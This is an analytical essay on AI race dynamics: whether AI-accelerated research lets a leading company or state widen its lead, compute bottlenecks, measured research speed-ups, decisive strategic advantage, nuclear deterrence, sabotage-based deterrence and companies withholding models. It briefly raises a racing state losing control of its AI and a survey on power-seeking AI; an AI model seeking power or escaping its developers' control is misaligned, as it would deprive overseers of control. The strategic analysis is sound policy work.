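For the lag to grow, the leader has to do research faster than the follower. It could do this by keeping its best model private. Suppose the private model triples the leader's research speed, while the best model available to anyone else doubles theirs. In twelve months, the leader does research that would have taken 36 months at the old human pace, and the follower does 24 months' worth. The gap grows by twelve months' worth of research.

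If a leader does research at three times the ordinary speed and a follower at twice the ordinary speed, a follower that starts the year four months behind has eight months' worth of ordinary research to make up. By the end of the year it has twenty months' worth to make up, which will take it ten months. Its lag has grown from four months to ten, even though neither side's research sped up during the year.

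If the leader releases the model instead, the follower also works at triple speed. The follower is still behind by what used to be eight months of research, but can now do that research in less than three months.

Withholding research tools matters so much to the argument because a general speed-up of AI research doesn't widen the leader's lead. If everyone has the same tools, the speed-up shortens the followers' lag. The lag grows when the leader keeps better research tools to itself or has some other advantage, such as more chips.

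### Compute as a bottleneck

A model that triples the speed of researchers would speed up research by less than the threefold assumed in the second example, because AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A company that gains the equivalent of a thousand researchers overnight still has the same number of chips.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a rough rule in which the speed of research and development rises with (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45, where labour means how fast the researchers work. Under this rule, with compute unchanged, tripling the speed of researchers makes research about 1.8 times faster, and doubling it makes research about 1.5 times faster. If the leader's researchers triple their speed and the follower's double theirs, as in the second example, the gap grows by about four and a half months'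 worth of research in a year, compared with twelve in the simple version. A follower with about 64 per cent more compute than the leader would keep pace despite its slower researchers.

The bottleneck also makes runaway acceleration less likely. If labour improves with the software but compute for experiments stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.55 − 1/r), so progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.8.

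Forethought replies that better software also means experiments need less compute. If someone finds a way to train a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, on a laptop, everyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. They could also turn to work that needs little compute, such as building better tools around an existing model.

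The first of these replies is the strongest. If the compute needed for each experiment falls at the same rate as the software improves, compute stops being a fixed input, and the threshold for acceleration drops from 1.8 back to 1. But this works only if small experiments remain informative. The benefits of some methods show up only in very large training runs, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can't do more of those unless each one needs less compute. Forethought also concedes that past researchers could pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and that this source of progress would disappear if hardware stopped growing.

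In practice, compute has kept growing, so the loop has not had to run on fixed hardware. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that compute grows threefold a year. By Greenblatt's rule, that multiplies the speed of research by about 1.6 each year without any help from AI. The growth in compute also gives whoever can buy the most chips a lead that does not depend on the loop.

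Training also takes time, and a run for a leading model can last months. If each generation of AI can build only a slightly better one, each round of improvement takes at least as long as a training run. With two-month runs, a leader four months ahead is two generations ahead, which may not be much. Forethought answers that companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can cut the run to a third of its length and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. That seems right, so training time is more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent it.

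### Diminishing returns

The best evidence on r comes from comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did this for image recognition, using the number of researchers as a measure of effort. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

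Forethought raises these figures because they measure only efficiency and not new abilities, which brings its best guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 if compute is fixed. Greenblatt's rule uses a different method, multiplying 1 to 4 by 0.55, and gives nearly the same range of 0.55 to 2.2. Forethought concludes that an acceleration driven by software alone is "at least decently likely".

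The estimates range from a clear fizzle to a violent acceleration, so they settle very little. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds some evidence of increasing returns, though highly uncertain, and calls for targeted experiments to measure them. The objection is a good one, because the number of researchers is a crude measure of effort, and the historical figures come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they can't show how much of the progress people would have made without that growth. Nobody has measured r well enough to be confident that it is above or below 1.

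### Catching up is easier than leading

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any company or state will build up a very large lead. They cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that each further advance at the frontier takes disproportionately more compute and data, so the leader needs more of both for its next advance than a follower needs to repeat the last one. A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal that model's weights.

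In the second example, the leader did 36 months' worth of research in the year and the follower did 24. The follower therefore keeps pace if repeating an advance takes two thirds as much research as making it first, and gains ground if it takes less. That threshold isn't demanding, because most research effort goes into things that don't work, and a follower who knows what did work can skip them.

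Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give the reply, which is that gains in algorithmic efficiency may not be subject to the diminishing returns that apply to compute and data. If each model finds better algorithms for the next, the leader could pull away quickly unless those gains also shrink with every step, so the outcome again depends on r.

Withholding a model also makes it harder to imitate. A follower can copy the answers of a model it can use and read about methods the leader publishes, but it can do neither if the leader keeps its best model and the methods behind it private. The leader then gains from both its own faster research and the follower's slower imitation. However, employees still take ideas with them when they change jobs.

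### How much faster research has become

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its own research, including tests of what its models can do alone. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, Anthropic had a team of AI agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

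In both cases people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer. Models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Mythos Preview the work up to that point and asked what it would do. Another model, acting as judge, was shown how the session turned out and rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

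Task results like these are weak evidence of how much faster a whole company works, because the parts of the work that AI does not speed up soon take up most of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher finishes the same projects only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

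The best public estimate of how much faster the researchers themselves work is Kwa's, from July 2026. It starts from Anthropic's report that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa treats research as a product of two ingredients, code and everything else, which took about half of researchers' time each before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor M, and researchers do everything else no faster than before, their output rises by:

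U = M^0.5

With M at 8, this gives 2.8. This is above the ceiling of 2 in the Amdahl example because, in this formula, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, for instance when a researcher runs ten quick experiments and thinks less about which one to run. Kwa found that making code a much better or much worse substitute for other work changes the estimate surprisingly little, keeping it between about 2.75 and 2.9. Sensible researchers would not have written eight times as much code if it were useless without extra thinking.

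Eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In a 2025 trial, METR found that developers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Correcting for code that is 1.8 times as long, and for the likelihood that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered with before, or writing code because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

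Surveys give higher numbers. When Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks this is somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the figure's meaning is unclear, and that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten its author's forecasts. People are also bad at judging how AI affects their productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent.

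An earlier Anthropic survey was even less informative. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its models could not easily replace entry-level researchers, and according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it based this mainly on the answers of 16 employees. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was so small.

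METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried to measure savings without self-reports. It used 5,305 transcripts of seven METR technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time without AI was 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person. METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, since people use AI most for the tasks it does best, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

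Because compute is a bottleneck, making researchers faster speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers who work 2.5 times as fast speed up research and development as a whole by about 1.7 times, and they would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double its speed. This agrees with Anthropic's August statement, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), that AI makes its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company treats a doubling as an early warning, and its greatest fear is a runaway acceleration, with the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scale-up within a year. The system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, describes that model's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research as "in line with current trends".

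If AI were already greatly speeding up AI progress, capabilities should be rising faster, and one sign suggests they are. The blog post *Over eight months of progress in two* examines the index Anthropic uses to track its models. Between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, the index rose by about 8 points, a rise that had previously taken about six months. However, this is a single jump between two models, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic does not believe AI assistance caused it.

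All of these figures compare Anthropic's staff with the same staff working without AI. The argument that followers will be shut out depends instead on how much more the leader's private models add than the best models available to followers. That difference is probably much smaller. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic is keeping a stronger model, Model 2, for internal use. On the company's test of diagnosing problems from its own past research, Model 2 solves 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

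Suppose, for illustration, that a private model like this makes the leader's researchers 3 times as fast, while the follower's models make its researchers 2.5 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, the leader would gain about two months' worth of research on the follower in a year, which the follower could make up in five or six weeks. A follower with a quarter more compute than the leader would not fall behind.

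## Whether being first would give a state power over its rivals

A state whose lead kept growing would still have to turn better AI into power over other states. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for world domination. Most of this debate concerns future AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent people at every mental task, and superintelligence would far surpass them.

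The case for racing depends on the winner being able to dominate the world, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, losing is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate the losers, who may catch up in time. A state could use AI to grow richer, build better weapons and bully its neighbours without coming close to world domination.

### Bostrom's argument from past races

Bostrom compared the lag between leader and follower in past technology races with the length of the takeoff, the time AI would need to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) gives the usual lag as a few months to a few years. The first American satellite, for example, followed Sputnik by less than four months. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started.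 If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts several months, either could happen. The follower might also have begun its own takeoff and still be far behind when the leader finishes, because progress accelerates towards the end.

In a dissent included in Grace's summary, AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling an invention to everyone than by using it alone. He added that a small group with better tools still does less research than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a project with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world. By the same estimate, a project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase, so the growth of AI budgets since 2014 has weakened this objection. Christiano also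 thought governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of an economically dominant company than to let it seize theirs, which is a good reason to treat decisive strategic advantage as a question about states.

### The case that a short lead could suffice

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case that a lead in AI would be decisive in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years.

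Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to create a decisive military lead very quickly, because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. If weapons research runs ten times as fast as before, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years at the old pace. For a three-month lead to be worth 25 years, research would have to run a hundred times as fast. His suggestion that a lead of months could be decisive therefore requires a much greater acceleration than his claim about years, unless the first superintelligence could do something decisive almost at once.

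The Gulf War is an imperfect guide to how much power a lead in AI would give a state. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had bombed it for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The coalition also fought with weapons that its forces already had in quantity and had trained to use. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the coalition's technology was so effective partly because the Iraqis made serious mistakes.

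AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang also suggest, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), that a state with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Some readers of Grace's summary had already objected to that comparison, arguing that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and to local rebels who joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI could find human allies too.

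The most ambitious proposed route to dominance is to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that could sabotage missiles on the ground, and defences that could stop any missiles the rival still launched. A cyber attack could come sooner, since superhuman AI hackers might shut down a rival's armed forces before the leader had built any new weapons.

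The slowest route to dominance is to outgrow the rival's economy. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year once robots do physical work, enough to build billions of drones. An economy that grows at 30 per cent a year for a decade becomes about ten times as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 3 per cent. But if the rival's boom begins two years later and is just as fast, the leader's economy ends up only about 1.6 times as large as the rival's. Growth alone would bring dominance only if the leader kept the rival from having a similar boom.

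### A rival one step behind

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* singles out one premise of the case for racing, that some possible AI would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage. A reader can accept this premise and still doubt that any state will ever have such an advantage, because by the time the leader has that AI, its rivals will have much better AI than they have today.

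Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop this objection by imagining that AI advances through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem to assume that there is a level at which AI defeats everyone below it, including a rival just one level down. If there is no such level, as may be the case, what matters is the size of the gap, and the leader gains nothing special by reaching any particular level first.

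Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that AI is more like the stealth bomber than the atomic bomb, except in a very fast takeoff. When the United States invented the atomic bomb, its enemies had only ordinary bombs, because there is no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city. Its enemies had no stealth bomber either, but their planes were only somewhat less stealthy. In a very fast takeoff, a rival six months behind could suddenly find that the leader has technologies it can barely understand.

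The main reply to the objection is that if progress accelerates sharply, a steady lag of a few months can briefly become a gap of many levels of capability, and the leader could attack during that time. A smaller lead might also be enough for some purposes. A slightly better AI could find a flaw in a military network that the defender's AI had missed, though a defender only one step behind would probably have found and fixed most other flaws.

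Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that a sudden acceleration makes loss of control more likely. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that a leader who kept control would fail to dominate. The objection is therefore strong if AI progress is fairly steady, but much weaker if an intelligence explosion occurs.

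### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

A rival with nuclear weapons doesn't need good AI to deter conquest. The political scientist James Fearon makes this objection in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of America's population, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

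To dominate a nuclear state, a state leading in AI would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons before they could be used or stop nearly all of them in flight. Fearon doubts that AI could make either reliable. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, since nobody can rehearse such an attack.

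Destroying all of a rival's weapons would require near-perfect reliability against each one. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons that could survive an ordinary attack, and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the leader has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent for each weapon, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. A successful attack on the system that sends launch orders could avoid this problem by disabling every weapon at once.

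Fearon proposes countering that threat by cutting the system off from outside networks and using code tables on paper. A worried state could also build decoys, move its weapons at random or keep missile submarines in large lakes that enemy submarines can't enter. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the state might smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities in advance. These measures are dangerous, but they make it hard to see how a leader could ever be confident of escaping retaliation.

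The usual reply is that superintelligence could do things that people can't foresee. Fearon thinks this makes discussion impossible, because a critic can always invent a new power to defeat each countermeasure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They are right, but an unknown power is a poor basis for planning, because a leading state that relied on it would risk losing its own cities if it didn't work.

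Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's nuclear forces, but he expects the threatened state to adapt. A better reply is that adapting could take years, and if the leader advanced from near parity to superintelligence in a few months, its rival might not know that it needed to adapt. Fearon still thinks few governments would launch a premeditated attack, given the consequences of failure. The danger seems greater in a crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike.

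Nuclear deterrence has limits even if it survives. It directly protects only the nine countries with nuclear weapons and allies that can rely on their promises. It is also more credible against conquest than against smaller losses. Fearon accepts that a state quick to use AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear rival. But he expects AI to favour defenders on the whole, because attacking troops have to cross open ground and better sensors make them easier to hit.

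### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding uses past industrial revolutions to argue that adoption matters more than invention. He examines how the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemistry and much of basic science, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many industries, partly because it trained so many mechanical engineers. Japan led in important electronics industries in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which spread computers more widely through its economy.

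Ding and Allan Dafoe applied this reasoning to armies in *Engines of power* (2023), with electricity as their main historical case. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that states will quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, because military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Fearon argues that even if an AI produced a brilliant plan for a swarm of drones, someone would still have to build the factories, settle disputes between departments and teach soldiers to use the swarm. Karl Mueller, a defence analyst writing in the same volume, expects major economies and armed forces to take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives. A follower could use those years to catch up. Slow adoption also partly explains why the American nuclear monopoly brought so little control.

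Advocates of a decisive lead can reply that AI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Systems that design weapons could also design the factories, write the training manuals and run the robots. This may well shorten the delay, though robots would still need materials, power and time. Software is a more serious exception to Ding's argument, because a cyber weapon can run on existing computers. A leader could use it long before AI had changed the rest of its military.

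Ding's argument also depends on followers being able to get the technology. Britain could not stop American manufacturers from using machine tools, and most countries could buy computers. If the leader denied its best AI to everyone else, only the leader could adopt it. Ding's history is therefore good evidence that an invention brings little power by itself, but it doesn't show what happens when a leader both adopts a technology widely and keeps it from others.

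### Why a rival might strike first

A state that expected a rival to gain complete power over it would have strong reasons to act before that happened. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing also give a reason not to race. The case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would regard an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished.

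States that are behind might start with cyber attacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Either could lead to nuclear war, but a government might prefer that risk to certain subjugation. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the states that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

They see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing and the leader would have no need to race either. The leader might keep its project secret, which is unlikely given the electricity, buildings, chips and staff it would need. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but that would require a very close race in which nobody had time for safety. Rivals might keep pace by stealing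 the leader's work, but if they can't steal it, they have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
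| State holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the state thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. That threshold depends on how much better it is to avoid a race than to win one. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above 50 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth less than winning alone, the state would do better to race whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

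Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less optimistic about the payoffs. In one version of their table, mutual restraint and racing alone are both worth 3, racing together is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a state that races still does just as well if its rival holds back and better if its rival races. Their case depends on the further claim that a state can influence its rival, because racing persuades the rival that it must race too, while holding back leaves room for an agreement.

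An agreement would need a way to check that both sides were keeping it. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to look into economic and military secrets. The industry of 2026 fits their description better, since the companies building the most advanced models also sell AI to the public and use many of the same chips and staff for both. Aschenbrenner also doubts that a treaty could hold, because he thinks either side could break out of it too easily and would have too much to gain from doing so.

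It is also uncertain whether a threatened state would attack. Rendall and colleagues note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think attitudes could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might also attack others to preserve its advantage.

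The trap is a problem mainly for people who believe that being first would bring a decisive advantage. Someone who expects only a modest gain has little reason to think a rival would go to war over it, but also has much less reason to race.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten one another's AI projects and want to make those threats a source of stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They might start with covert sabotage, then move to overt cyber attacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Every state would know this, so none would try to gain sole control.

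The proposal has an advantage over racing, because a state that has fallen behind in AI may still be able to damage a data centre and so protect itself without catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the arrangement would last. Sabotage can delay a large training run, but it can't stop researchers from improving algorithms and chips. As these improve, a project will need fewer chips to reach the same capability and will be easier to hide or divide among many sites. Cyber attacks might also do too little damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand centrifuges around 2010, slowed Iran's uranium enrichment but did not end it.

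The threat also depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. A company that protects its model weights from foreign spies also makes covert sabotage harder, and it might use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses. If sabotage and cyber attacks stopped working, a rival would be left with missiles, and it might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was under way there.

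Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, because governments can usually tell whether someone has launched a missile. To deter a rival's AI project, a government would have to judge how capable an unfinished model was about to become, which even the model's developers may not know. The threat would also fail if the rival didn't believe the government was frightened enough to carry it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states would be tempted to sabotage threatening projects even if nobody designed a system of deterrence, and that stabilising measures could channel that impulse. This fairly answers the complaint that the proposal invents a new danger, but it doesn't show that the measures would work, especially if nobody can agree on how much progress is too much. Deterrence by sabotage looks more like a way to gain time than a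 lasting settlement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it may be worth considering for that purpose, though they can't say whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

### What racers know about one another

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the temptation to cut corners in a race to build AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out safe. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. In the model, a disaster becomes more likely as the teams learn more about their own and one another's skill. For example, suppose two teams each have a skill that is a random number between 0 and 1, and each regards losing as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including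 its own, both choose a precaution of one half, which gives a 50 per cent chance of a safe outcome. If both know everything, the leader can take only as much precaution as the size of its lead without risking defeat. The lead averages one third, so the chance of a safe outcome falls to about 33 per cent.

Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which governments can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI. She thinks a faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. The two arguments are about different dangers, since openness could prevent a war that begins with a false alarm but also push a leader to skimp on safety once it learned that its rival was close behind. Inspections would avoid this problem if they showed that nobody was racing, but might make matters worse if they revealed a close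 race.

The model also lends some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a long lead is good for safety, because a leader could give up part of that lead to do more safety work. But the leader would have to want to do this.

### Whether it is a race at all

In reply to President Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that nobody can win, because there is no finish line. The space race had a clear end when astronauts reached the Moon, whereas states will go on improving military AI indefinitely. Knowledge also leaks, so when the leader speeds up, its followers often do too. The only way to win for good would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who want such a victory should say so openly.

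Some who argue that the AI race has no finish line acknowledge that AI able to improve itself could create a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Their confidence seems too high, because estimates of the returns to research are so uncertain. If these limits might not hold, the absence of a finish line is less reassuring, since even a temporary lead could last long enough for a state to do irreversible harm.

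Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that companies and governments may well be hurrying to develop AI, but it doesn't follow that hurrying best serves their own interests. She compares them to cities that are each dragging a giant wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and if they contain soldiers, a city gains nothing by getting its horse inside first.

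The distinction matters because people use the race to justify risking other people's lives and to dismiss cooperation as hopeless. Both arguments assume that moving faster brings an advantage. It may, just as a Trojan horse might contain treasure, but rivals' behaviour is poor evidence of whether it does.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, agree that a race would be a mistake but take the possibility of decisive superiority seriously. They identify three risks. A country that starts a race might lose it. The race might cause a war, as governments automate more military decisions, misjudge the balance of power or fear that it is shifting against them. And the winner might lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would have the advantage they were racing for. They consider only the last of these risks new to arms races. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of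 AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States build a lead in AI, use part of that lead to make AI safe, and then offer other countries a settlement. Amadori and colleagues quote his terms, which include a promise not to interfere in those countries' affairs and a share of AI's peaceful benefits. As in the Baruch Plan, the leader would negotiate from a position its rivals could not match. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States reached that position, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use its lead to make AI safe, since it has shown little concern for safety.

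They don't think China is clearly racing. Its public statements and behaviour don't suggest an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that Americans created almost all of the narrative of such a race. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

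This evidence is useful but limited, because American officials misjudged both the German and the Soviet bomb projects, and a government that decided to race for superintelligence would have strong reasons to hide it. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should avoid provoking a race and work with China on AI safety, so that whoever builds superintelligence first is more likely to know how to keep it under control.

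## How AI companies can withhold advances

How far rivals trail a leading AI company depends partly on what the leader lets them have. A company can't stop others from building AI, but it controls what it publishes, which models it sells and to whom. Its options, from roughly weakest to strongest, are to keep its methods secret, forbid customers to build competing models, cut off a particular customer, release a model only to chosen partners, or release nothing. AI companies had done all of these by the end of 2026.

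### Keeping methods secret

Google's researchers published the transformer openly in 2017, and for some years most leading developers also published their work openly. OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023, when it left GPT-4's size, design, training data and training method out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety.

Companies now normally keep details of their strongest closed models secret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, runs to 319 pages. Yet *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter of AI researcher Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic has not disclosed the number of weights, architecture, training data or training methods.

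A follower that doesn't know the leader's methods will repeat some of the leader's failed experiments. But it can hire people who know those methods, read what other companies publish about their own, and study how the leader's model behaves.

Withholding the details of an advance may delay competitors by only a few months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI hid those steps from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model of the same kind and explained how it had trained the model.

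### Terms against competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. A critic writing as mkotlikov adds in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that Anthropic's consumer terms also forbid building competing products, and that its usage policy separately bans distillation. The critic finds this hypocritical because Anthropic trained its own models on text from the open internet.

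A follower that obeys such terms can't use the leader's model for work that would help it catch up, though it can use the model for everything else. Switching to another big supplier doesn't help much, because the terms are similar. For that work, the follower has to rely on open-weight models or models of its own.

A follower that ignores the leader's terms loses nothing until the leader identifies it. The terms therefore hold back scrupulous companies more than unscrupulous ones, which is a problem for a policy meant to promote safety. Anthropic acknowledged this in the Fable 5 system card, which justified technical limits as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

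### Cutting off Windsurf

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Windsurf was a start-up with a popular AI coding tool, and news outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy it for around $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said the company was short of compute and wanted to save it for long-term customers.

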